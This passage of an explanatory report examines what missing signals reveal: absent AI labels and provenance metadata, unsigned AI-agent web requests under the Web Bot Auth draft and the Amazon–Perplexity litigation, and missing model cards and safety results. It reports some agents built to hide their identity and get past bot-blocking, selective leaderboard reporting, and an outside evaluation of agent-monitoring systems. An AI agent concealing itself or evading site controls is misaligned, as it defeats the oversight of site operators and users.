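Resemble has a commercial interest in finding a lot of undisclosed AI, and it used its own product to identify AI files. If that product wrongly flagged 2% of genuine files, about 700 of the 3,379 flags would be mistakes. The count could also be too low, because Resemble didn't check the sound in its main collection. In a separate set of betting and cryptocurrency ads, sound alone accounted for 62 of the 142 fakes. Neither kind of error would change the finding that advertisers rarely mention AI, since even 1,000 mistaken flags would leave more than 2,000 undisclosed files. However, Resemble counted disclosures in the ad text, which is separate from Meta's own "AI info" label.

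Resemble also checked 971 files from Meta's public ad archive for provenance metadata and found none. Either the advertisers' tools never wrote any, or it was lost when Meta processed the uploads. Either way, someone who finds no metadata in an archived ad learns nothing about whether AI made it.

### What the makers of the marks say

The companies and standards bodies behind these marks mostly warn against inferring much from a missing one. OpenAI's public tool checks images, audio and PDFs for OpenAI's own marks, and does not look for content from other companies' models. OpenAI tells users that a file with no detectable mark may still have come from its tools, for example because the file predates the marks, came from an unsupported product, or lost its metadata when it was edited or shared. *Content provenance*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says to treat a negative result as "an absence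 of detected evidence, not proof that the content is human-created".

Developers using the software can distinguish a missing credential from a broken one, but social media users don't see the difference. An image whose credential fails validation gets the same overall "not detected" result as an image with no credential, but a second field lists the credential as trusted, valid, invalid or not present. An invalid credential means the file once had a record and something is now wrong with it, perhaps because of tampering or just a later edit.

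C2PA describes provenance as "not always complete" and says that a valid credential establishes who signed a record and that nobody has tampered with it, but not that the record is true. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes C2PA's standard, adds that credentials don't indicate whether an image is fake. A missing credential therefore can't indicate that either.

IPTC describes C2PA metadata as "removable by design", since many tools and platforms have legitimate reasons to remove it, and acknowledges that credentials cannot identify AI content that has none. But it hopes that a missing credential will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy, and expects audiences to grow suspicious of such content as credentials become common.

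These positions are hard to reconcile while so few genuine photographs have credentials. IPTC's list of cameras that add credentials consists mainly of professional models from Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony, along with Google's Pixel phones. News publishers who want to sign their identity into a credential have to pay between hundreds and a few thousand dollars a year for a certificate, and more than that to change their production systems. If audiences became suspicious of unlabeled posts before most honest photographers and small publishers could add credentials, many of the people they suspected would be honest.

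### Do partial labels still help?

One defence of partial labeling is that the labels that do appear are useful, whatever the missing ones mean. In a feed of 1,000 images, 300 of them AI-made, Instagram's March rate would put labels on 43. Viewers would learn that those 43 were almost certainly AI-made, but their estimate of the chance that any other image was AI-made would fall only from 30% to 27%. Indicator notes that billions of labels have already gone out, so even a low rate informs many people. LinkedIn's experience also shows that coverage can be complete for any company whose marks a platform reads.

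This defence works best if viewers ignore missing labels, but the experiments described earlier suggest that they don't ignore them completely. Maurice Jakesch, a social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned in connection with the March audit that incomplete labeling could affect trust in unexpected ways. The earlier estimate, based on the German Instagram study, was that labels begin to reduce average belief in AI images once they cover between 10% and 17% of them. Instagram's 14% falls inside that range, so its labels may have made people slightly more or slightly less likely to believe AI images overall. LinkedIn and Pinterest were well above the range in the audit, and would remain above it even if half of all AI posts never got a label.

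The defence is also stronger for careless posts than for deliberate deception, because deceivers have the most reason to avoid a label. A platform that labels mostly careless or harmless posts still helps viewers who would otherwise mistake an illustration for a photograph.

Marks are most useful to people who don't draw conclusions from a missing one. A fact-checker who finds OpenAI's watermark in a supposed news photograph has strong evidence against it within seconds. If there is no mark, the fact-checker still has to trace the first person who posted the picture and compare the scene with other images of the place.

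## What does an unsigned request tell a website?

Most unsigned web requests never had a signature, whereas an unlabeled photo may have lost its label on the way to the viewer. People's browsers don't sign requests, and few AI agents do, so site operators still identify visitors mainly by older methods, all of which can mislead.

### How agents identify themselves

Browsers and most other web software send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program. Anyone can copy another program's string, so it doesn't prove which program sent the request. Meunier and Major add that the string has to both identify the program and get pages to display properly. An agent built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, may therefore call itself Chrome even if its operator would be happy for sites to recognise it as an agent.

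An operator can also publish the IP addresses that its agents use, which are harder to fake than a string. But many operators rent their servers from a cloud company, so an address is weak evidence of which business is using it. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the addresses may have a bad reputation from earlier users. A third option is to agree a secret password with each site, which is impractical with more than a few sites.

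Signed requests are meant to avoid these problems. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on them, Web Bot Auth. On 1 September 2026 the group adopted the draft by Meunier of the network company Cloudflare and Major of Google. The draft is still a work in progress and expires in March 2027 unless the group renews or replaces it.

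### One signed request, step by step

Suppose a shopping agent asks an online shop for a product page. Before it sends any requests, its operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one in a directory at a web address it controls. The agent then adds three headers to its request:

- **Signature-Agent** gives the web address that leads to the operator's public keys.
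- **Signature-Input** lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the times when it was created and expires, and the ID of the key.
- **Signature** contains the signature itself.

The shop's server fetches the directory, unless it has a recent copy, and finds the key with the matching ID. It uses that key to check the signature against the signed parts of the request, which include at least the shop's domain name and the address in the Signature-Agent header. If someone has altered either, or the signature has expired, the check fails.

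The server has to look up the address and the key together. If it searched only for the key, an attacker could sign a request with its own key, which the server already knows from an earlier visit, and put Google's address in the Signature-Agent header. The server would find the key, confirm the signature and credit the request to Google. Google could not detect this, because the server would never have fetched Google's directory.

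A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign, whether anyone authorised the request or even whether the signer sent it. If the signature covers only the shop's domain name, anyone who intercepts it can reuse it for any page on the site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, and an agent can also limit reuse to a single page by including that page in the signature. If someone steals a key, the operator can remove it from the directory, but sites will keep accepting it until they refresh their copies of the directory.

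Sometimes the server can't complete the check, for example because the directory fails to load. Meunier and Major want sites to treat such a request as unverified, rather than verified or invalid. If the directory loads but no longer lists the key, they take that as evidence that the operator has withdrawn it. If the directory doesn't load, the server has no new information about the key and should keep any copy it has. Otherwise an outage at one operator would cancel its keys on every site at once.

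### When there is no signature

The draft takes the same view of requests with no signature. In a passage added during revision, Meunier and Major write that a verifier who sees no signature "has learned nothing about the sender". The verifier has not learned that the sender is automated, human or evading anything. Sites may still treat requests they cannot attribute however they like, but Meunier and Major say that the protocol gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

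By the coverage formula, this is nearly right while few agents sign but would be wrong if most did. Suppose that out of every 1,000 requests to a site, people send 700, honest agents send 270, and abusive agents, which never sign, send 30. The table shows what the site could infer from a missing signature as more honest agents sign.

| Honest agents' requests that are signed | Chance that an unsigned request comes from an agent | Chance that an unsigned request is abusive | The same chance if the site knows that an agent sent it |
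|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 3.0% | 10% |
| 5% | 29% | 3.0% | 10% |
| 50% | 19% | 3.5% | 18% |
| 90% | 8% | 4.0% | 53% |

If 5% of machines sign their requests, a missing signature tells the site almost nothing, as Meunier and Major say. If 90% sign, an unsigned request is very probably from a person. This follows from treating the signature as a disclosure that the visitor is a machine, though a suspicious operator might conclude the opposite.

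The chance that an unsigned request is abusive barely changes, however many honest agents sign. Even if all of them did, only 30 of the 730 unsigned requests (4.1%) would be abusive, because people would still send the other 700. A missing signature becomes strong evidence of abuse only when the site has some other reason to think a machine sent the request. The Google-Agent example in an earlier section gave a stronger result at high coverage because it counted only requests that used the agent's name, which left out people.

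The last column also depends on abusive agents never signing their requests. The protocol doesn't stop them from signing, and an operator whose address gets a bad reputation can switch to a new one. If a third of the abusive requests were signed, the 53% would fall to 43%.

### Asking for a signature

Meunier and Major say that a site learns nothing from an unsigned request, but they allow the site to reject it. The site can reply with the code 403 ("forbidden") and a header that describes the signature it wants. An agent that can sign can then try again. The two positions are compatible because a site can require a signature without suspecting requests that lack one, just as a shop may ask every customer for identification.

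Asking for a signature makes its absence more informative, since an agent that could sign but doesn't has turned down a direct request. However, the site still can't distinguish agents that refuse from those that have no key. People's browsers have no key either, so a person would see an error page. If the site in the example responded to every unsigned request by asking for a signature when only 5% of honest agents' requests were signed, it would turn away about 957 legitimate requests to stop 30 abusive ones. Some of the honest agents might come back with a signature, but none of the people could.

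The refusal makes more sense at an address that only software should visit, such as a data feed for other companies' programs, or when a visitor requests pages far faster than a person could read them.

### How many agents sign?

The most systematic survey of how agents identify themselves is the 2025 AI Agent Index, by Leon Staufer and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, MIT and other institutions. According to its *Further Details*, the researchers chose 30 widely used or commercially significant agents from 95 candidates. Seven experts filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its abilities, safety testing and behaviour towards websites. They used only public information available on 31 December 2025 and did not test the agents. For 21 of the 30 agents, they found no documented default for disclosing that the agent is an AI. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

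An agent listed in the Index with no documented default may still identify itself, since its developer may not have written about it. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% replied, and only four with substantive comments. The figure of 21 is therefore better evidence of what developers publish than of what their agents do. Site operators have the same problem when they try to find out how an agent will announce itself.

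One of the 30 agents in the Index signed its requests, or about 3%. The share of agent requests that are signed could be higher or lower, because the Index counted products, not requests. Thirteen of the 30 were tools for automating work inside companies, and some of these may rarely visit public websites. The five browser-based agents are more relevant to a site operator, and none of them signed. They included ChatGPT Atlas, a browser made by OpenAI, which also makes ChatGPT Agent.

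This difference probably arises because the two products run in different places. ChatGPT Agent browses from OpenAI's servers, where the company can keep a private key secret. Atlas runs on the user's computer, and a key shipped inside software on millions of computers would soon leak. OpenAI's servers could sign for the browser, but they would then have to be involved in each request. Signing therefore suits agents that run in the cloud better than agents that run in a user's own browser, so a missing signature is less surprising from a browser agent.

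The Index is now almost a year old, and Google has since begun to sign some of its agents' requests. Meunier and Major note that most web requests are unsigned, but they don't give the share of agent traffic that is signed. If a developer publishes its agent's IP addresses, a site operator can measure that share for the agent on their own site by counting how many requests from those addresses have a valid signature. This doesn't work for agents that look like ordinary browsers, which are the agents an operator most wants to know about.

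The Index also found that browser-based agents often ignore robots.txt, a file that sites use to ask automated visitors to avoid certain pages, and that some developers design their agents to get past bot-blocking systems. Developers defend this by saying that the agent acts for a user. Sites have no way to verify that, and a legal dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has centered on whether acting for a user matters.

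### Amazon and Perplexity

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a browser much like Chrome but with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Judge Milan Smith (2026) writes in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this once the Assistant began to do so.

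According to Judge Smith, the dispute arose mainly because Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string showing when a user had activated the agent. With that string, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant. Comet's requests did carry a name, but Amazon considers it misleading. The technology blog Educated Guesswork identifies three complaints in Amazon's lawsuit, which are that Comet exposes users to security risks, deprives them of Amazon's personalised shopping experience and advertises itself as Chrome. Only the last is about identification. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

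MediaPost's *Amazon To Perplexity Agents* reports that Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter, apparently objecting mainly that Perplexity's agent did not identify itself when making a purchase. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained. A week later an appeals court put the order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

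On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order. Judge Smith reasoned that the law applies to whoever gains entry to a computer, and that on the evidence so far this was the user, with the Assistant as a tool. He relied on the description of the technology in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), written for a group that included the browser maker Mozilla. They explained that only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon, and that Perplexity's servers never do so directly. Judge Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

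The ruling changes what the missing identification means. If the customer is the visitor, the omission looks more like a shopper not mentioning which software they are using than like Perplexity hiding its presence from Amazon, which had told it to stay away. Judge Smith stressed that the decision was narrow. It did not cover claims under other laws, it left open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity was in control, and it did not limit Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service.

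Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

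That same weekend, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a popup saying that an unauthorised AI agent had broken the conditions of use they had agreed to. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods because it uses them from secure storage.

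Amazon evidently recognised Muse by some other means, since it says that Muse doesn't identify itself. It had done the same with Comet, but the district judge noted that its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. A site may learn little from a missing identifier, but a large company can often identify the agent anyway. A small shop probably can't, so it has more to gain from agents that identify themselves.

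The dispute also shows why a developer might deliberately leave an agent unidentified without meaning harm. Perplexity had a commercial reason to omit the string, because Amazon, which launched its own AI agents in 2025, would have used it to block the Assistant. The appeals court found little evidence that the Assistant had harmed Amazon. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. A site operator who discovers that an agent has hidden its identity learns that the developer expected it to be blocked, but not that it will do damage.

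### Should sites treat unsigned traffic as suspect?

The best argument for suspicion is that signed agents are easier to block than agents that imitate browsers, so unless sites penalise unsigned requests, honest operators are at a disadvantage to evasive ones. Sites also have good reasons to want to know when a machine is visiting, such as limiting the load on their servers or finding out who is responsible when an order goes wrong. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which work openly with the restaurants whose food they sell and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part.

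The comparison is weaker for an agent inside someone's own browser. A delivery app is a business that deals with the restaurant, whereas the Ninth Circuit saw the Assistant as the customer's tool. The court also thought that barring it would "impair consumer choice". According to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. If a site refused every visitor it suspected of being an undeclared agent, it would turn away some people with unusual browsers, who would have no signature to show.

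Signing can also reduce a user's privacy. A company that runs one agent for a million customers reveals only its own name when it signs. Someone who runs an agent at home, with a key that nobody else uses, would reveal the same identity to every site the agent visits, and the sites could link those visits. For this reason, Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to a particular person and suggest that a key should represent a role or a company. They also say that the protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that doesn't want to identify itself. If every agent had to sign, people who care about privacy would have to choose between identifying themselves and relying on a large provider.

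The IETF is also considering anonymous bot authentication. The IETF's (2026) agenda for the working group's July meeting allotted 40 minutes to a separate draft on it, the same time as signed requests. If a site could confirm that a visitor met some standard without learning who it was, refusing unsigned requests would reduce privacy less. Until such a scheme exists, a missing signature may simply mean that the sender values anonymity.

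Signing takes little technical work for small developers. They need a key, a web address at which to publish it and software to sign each request, and they don't have to register with anyone. Getting sites to trust them is harder, because a valid signature from an unknown address only lets a site recognise the same address next time. If a site admits only agents it has already heard of, it will let in Google and OpenAI but turn away a new developer who also signs. Meunier and Major designed the protocol to work without any prior relationship between agent and site, but they leave each site to decide whom to trust.

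The harm depends on how a site treats visitors it suspects. A site can slow down any visitor that requests thousands of pages without affecting ordinary people or needing to know whether the visitor is human. Asking a customer to confirm a purchase takes a few seconds and protects them from an agent's mistake as well as from fraud. Refusing everyone without a signature does far more harm and, on the figures above, mostly shuts out people. Meunier and Major advise sites to keep using address checks, lists of approved visitors and reputation systems during the rollout, and to treat a request whose signature they cannot verify like any other unidentified request.

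A missing signature justifies a firmer response when the request claims to come from an agent whose developer signs nearly all of its requests. This makes impersonation easier to catch than concealment. A missing signature is suspicious in a request that claims to come from Google-Agent, but not in one from an agent that calls itself Chrome.

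## What does a missing model card or test result tell you?

A reader who looks for a model card and finds none still knows whose model it is, whereas a website often can't tell who sent an unsigned request. The reader can check whether similar developers usually publish a card, and can often guess whether this one had any test results to report. The answers differ greatly between sharing sites, where people have uploaded millions of models, and the dozen or so companies that build the most capable ones.

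### Sharing sites, where missing documentation is normal

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, while working at Google. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, later adopted the idea. Sections on bias, risks and limitations are still optional there and often thin, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

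About a third of the models have no card. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted 2,305,649 models on 22 December 2025 and found no card for 753,881 of them. The share was about the same earlier that year, when Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models. Half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. When people adapt one model into another, the new card tends to be shorter and contain more template text.

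Popular models are better documented, but estimates of how much better depend on the method. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75% had some safety content. Their search keywords included "capabilities" and "availability", so a card could count as having safety content without reporting any safety tests. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used software to extract standard fields from the pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The software found a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%, technical limitations for 17%, and a statement of intended use for none. The last result must be partly due to software errors. *Learning From the Best* (2026) checked 18 popular cards and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12.

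Safety information has been scarce for years. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Liang and colleagues, which analyzed 32,111 Hugging Face model cards and found them notably weak on limitations and evaluation.

Models on Hugging Face have so little documentation that a missing test result is almost no evidence of concealment. In Dye's model, if 5% of uploaders have run a safety test, fewer than 3% of those who report nothing are hiding a result. If 95% have run one, the share rises to 78%.

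A missing result is also weak evidence about the model itself. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, 10% of sound models have a safety assessment, and no flawed model does. A model without an assessment then has an 11% chance of being flawed. If 90% of sound models had one, the chance would be 53%.

Missing cards are rare among the 500 most downloaded models, but that doesn't make them a warning. A card is as easy to write for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so flawed models may have cards about as often as sound ones. None of these studies tested whether undocumented models are less safe. Chae and colleagues found that documentation depends on who publishes the model. Cards from Meta and Google contained more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models, while the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. A thin card is therefore better evidence about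 its publisher's habits than about the particular model.

Many uploads are also copies or adaptations of other models. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 30% of 1.92 million models named the model they came from. Someone who finds no card on a compressed copy of a Llama model can read Meta's card for the original. That card helps explain the copy's purpose and training, but it is less useful for judging safety, because later training can weaken a model's safeguards.

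### Developers who are expected to test

The companies that build the most capable models almost certainly have test results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each state in a published safety framework that they use outside evaluators where appropriate or feasible. Such statements make a later silence easier to interpret, because the developer very likely has results to report. xAI said that it had tested Grok 4 but kept the results private, so its customers were left only to ask why.

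The group is also small enough for outsiders to follow each member. They can compare a developer that hasn't published with its competitors and with its own earlier releases, and journalists can ask it for an explanation. Nobody could do that for the owners of 753,881 undocumented models. But a dozen companies are too few for a stable coverage figure. If one of 13 stops publishing, coverage falls by about eight percentage points, so readers have to judge each case using what they know about the company.

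Stanford researchers score this group in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has 100 indicators on topics such as the data, labor and computing power behind a model. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 13 companies averaged 41 in the December 2025 edition, down 17 points from the previous year. Some of the fall came from the researchers making several indicators stricter, but that is less likely to explain all of Meta's drop from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, and not on industry-wide incentives. If customers punished silence, as in the unraveling argument, companies would have a common reason to disclose more.

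Participation in the Index is voluntary, and a company that doesn't submit a report may still publish a great deal elsewhere. For the 2024 edition, 14 companies submitted reports about themselves, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). For the next edition, seven did, and the researchers prepared reports on the other six: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). Although Anthropic was one of those six, its Claude Code was the only product for which the AI Agent Index found information in every safety category.

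### Agents built on someone else's model

Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), and no information about outside testing for 23. Thirteen of the agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

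The companies behind those four also make the underlying models. Most other agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so their developers may feel that the model's own system card is enough, though an agent's risks also depend on its tools, its memory and how it plans. Developers of business software also omit safety tests because they tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and legal compliance. HubSpot, for example, had a security firm try to break into its Breeze agents, but published neither the methods nor the results.

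The high rate of silence doesn't show how many developers are hiding results. If customers were as sceptical as Dye's model assumes, a silence rate of 25 in 30 would mean that about 31% of developers held results and one silent developer in six was concealing them. But most developers may have had results and seen no penalty for keeping them private. The researchers relied on public information, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

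Known security problems don't show what a missing model card or test result means either. The researchers found incidents or reported concerns for eight agents. These included Claude Code, whose developer disclosed the most, and Manus, which tied for the least, with information in one of eight safety categories. Well-known products attract more attention from security researchers, so a clean record may mean only that few people have looked.

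A missing safety result is more informative when the developer has published capability results. Nine of the 30 agents had published scores on capability tests, often without a safety evaluation. A developer that reports how well its agent writes code has shown that it can run tests and publish the results, so a lack of staff or money is a less convincing explanation for missing safety results.

### Results missing from a published card

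A missing test may be harder to notice than a missing model card. Milgrom's rule treats unreported results as no better than the worst one reported, but readers can apply it only if they know which other results the developer has.

The best evidence of selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. Developers and journalists widely quote the resulting ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the site had an undisclosed policy of letting a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month or so before it released Llama 4.

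Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when every version is equally good, because each score contains some random error. If Meta's 27 versions had been identical in quality, the highest score would on average have been about two standard errors above their true level. Readers who knew about all 27 versions could allow for this, but those who saw only one score had no reason to suspect that any were missing. Most earlier examples of silence in this report left a visible gap, such as a photograph without a label, but nothing marked the 26 unpublished scores.

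Meta's versions were probably not identical, and releasing the best of several candidates is a normal way to develop a product. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but they object to letting companies retract scores. They recommend that the site publish every score permanently and allow each company about three private versions at a time. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Cohere also tested versions privately, to measure the advantage for the study.

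### Cards that arrive late

A missing model card means less on release day than a month later. In the weeks before Google published its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, users could not tell whether one was coming.

Suppose that of ten comparable releases, five have a model card on the first day, four get one within six weeks and one never does. If a card is missing on the first day, there is an 80% chance that it is only late. If two of the four late cards arrive within three weeks, the chance falls to 67% for a card still missing then. After six weeks it is zero. You can therefore infer more from a missing card as time passes, but the information becomes less useful because many customers will already have adopted the model. A developer can shorten this period of doubt by announcing a date for the card, because if the card is still missing after that date, the developer has broken a promise.

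### Good reasons to keep a result private

A developer may withhold some findings because they would help attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that Anthropic published summaries of the model's performance but shared details of unpatched flaws only through a confidential process for getting them fixed. Readers knew the results existed and why some details were missing, so the omission gave them no reason to suspect bad faith.

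Other developers have no result because the test wasn't worth running or they weren't able to run it. A model that identifies birdsong doesn't need a biological weapons evaluation, and a student who shares a small language model may not have the expertise to run one. These explanations are much less convincing from a company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of people.

A developer may also stay silent because competitors may take a safety warning as a sign that it is ahead. Ding models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, which also benefits the laboratory because it would share in the losses from an accident. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may conclude that the laboratory has made progress and, in response, speed up its own research.

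The laboratory compares the benefit of warning with the cost of reporting and the risk of provoking the rival. It warns if

k < b − K × x

where k is the cost of preparing the report, b is the benefit, K is the loss if the rival speeds up and x is the chance that it does so after a warning. A laboratory with a valuable lead has a larger K, so it stays silent more often.

In Ding's numerical example, b is 4, K is 3 for advanced laboratories and 1 for the others, and the cost of reporting is uniformly distributed between 0 and 12. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Of the advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding, 18% publish it, compared with 28% of the others. The rival would put the chance that a laboratory with such a finding is advanced at 70%, but lowers it to 60% if the laboratory chose to publish, because advanced laboratories publish less often.

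Silence also provides little reassurance in Ding's example, which assumes that 20% of laboratories have a dangerous finding. Most of those laboratories say nothing, so one that has issued no warning still has a 16% chance of having such a finding. It may not be hiding a poor product, but the danger is the same. A government preparing for an attack could not excuse the silence, even if a customer deciding whether to trust the developer could.

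These numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real laboratories. Ding also assumes that a warning reveals only the hazard, whereas Anthropic also published information about its model's abilities. According to Ding, we can't tell from public records whether that announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

When Ding adds a confidential channel to defenders to the example, the chance that a public warning provokes the rival falls from 61% to 8%. About 31% of advanced laboratories and 33% of the others then report their findings, publicly or confidentially. Rewarding public warnings is riskier, because a larger reward leads to more warnings but also makes the rival speed up more often. In the example, a large enough reward leaves the world less safe than if nobody could issue a warning.

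### Would "not tested" and "withheld" entries help?

If every developer filled in the same form, omissions would be visible. Chae and colleagues have drafted one for models that anyone can download. It includes "Not tested" as an answer to whether users can extract the developer's hidden instructions, and it has a space for anything "Not evaluated or insufficiently tested". The AI Agent Index makes a similar distinction. It uses "None" when its researchers confirmed that something did not exist, "None found" when they found no public information, and "Not applicable" when the question was irrelevant. Outsiders can often enter only "None found", even though the developer knows the answer.

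If developers filled in the form honestly, readers could distinguish those that had run no test from those withholding poor results. In the simple version of Dye's model, when 90% of developers hold test results, readers value a silent developer's product at 0.24. With the form, a developer that had run no test could say so, and readers would value its product at the average, 0.5. Developers with poor results would have to choose "withheld", which readers would treat as bad news.

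The improvement depends on developers answering honestly, because "not tested" is hard to check. If lying carried no risk, every developer with a poor result would tick that box, and readers would value it at 0.24, the same as silence. But the form would add some risk, because a former employee or a court could expose a false "not tested" as a lie, whereas a blank is only an omission. A developer with a lot to lose might therefore prefer to publish a mediocre result.

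Honest entries could also discourage testing. If readers value untested models at 0.5, a developer that expects a score of 0.3 would do better to skip the test. Readers can reduce this temptation by considering who is answering. "Not tested" is an ordinary answer from a student on Hugging Face, but a company that has promised to test for biological risks would be admitting that it broke its promise.

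In a row about dangerous capabilities, "withheld" would suggest an alarming result, because a developer with a reassuring one would normally publish it. Ding's advanced laboratories want to keep that information from their rivals, so they might withhold every result in the row, good or bad, which would make the entry uninformative again.

An outside evaluator could limit both problems. Charnock and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to what its employees have. The developer could redact sensitive information from the evaluator's public report, but not findings that are merely unfavorable, and the evaluator would state whether a redaction affected the conclusions. An evaluator with access to internal records could also check whether a test marked "not tested" had been run.

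Developers have begun to allow this kind of access on a small scale. In March 2026 one employee of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident, but they couldn't query the model involved. The heads of both companies have since promised to host such evaluators. How much outsiders learn will depend on the terms, which range from publishing a detailed report to not publicly acknowledging the assessment at all.

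A form can also contain only placeholder text. Erfan and colleagues found a description for nearly all of the 97,940 models they examined, but only 211 of these descriptions, or 0.2%, contained more than a placeholder. Chae and colleagues worry that too many questions would make the useful answers hard to find, and they make the section for safety test scores optional. Missing scores do not invalidate their form, so a developer can complete everything else and leave readers to guess why the scores are absent. If that section required a reason, the developer would have to write one more line.

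Readers might still underreact when they are told why a result is missing. In the laboratory game by Jin and colleagues, players knew that a blank meant the information had been withheld, and they still guessed too high.

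## Do mandates make silence informative?

A mandate requires some group of senders to give a signal. This raises coverage, and if one of those senders stays silent, it is breaking a rule, so there are fewer innocent explanations for its silence.

Both effects are limited to what the rule covers. Suppose again that 300 of every 1,000 images on a feed are AI-made. A law applies to the tools that made 80% of them, and labels reach viewers on 95% of those images but on only 10% of the rest. Coverage is then 78%, and an unlabeled image has a 9% chance of being AI-made, compared with 30% for any image on the feed. Perfect compliance would lower the chance only to 7%, because the remaining unlabeled AI images would come from tools outside the law.

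A viewer can recognise a breach only if they know the rule applied. A customer can name the company behind a frontier model and look up its duties, but someone looking at a stranger's photograph doesn't know whether AI made it, which tool was used, or whether the person who posted it had to label it.

### Evidence from older mandates

Jin and colleagues cite a study of salad dressing as evidence that voluntary disclosure stays incomplete. Until 1994, most American food makers could choose whether to print nutrition information. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, combined supermarket scanner data with the fat content of dressings from before and after labels became compulsory. Before the mandate, all the low-fat dressings had labels and most of the fattier ones did not, so unraveling had started with the low-fat dressings and stopped partway. Fat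 content still varied widely among the unlabeled dressings. Once the law required labels, the fattiest dressings lost significant market share.

That loss is evidence that shoppers had not assumed the worst of every unlabeled bottle, because if they had, a label could only have improved their opinion of it. However, the comparison is mostly between the periods before and after the mandate, so a growing dislike of fat in the same years could explain part of the change.

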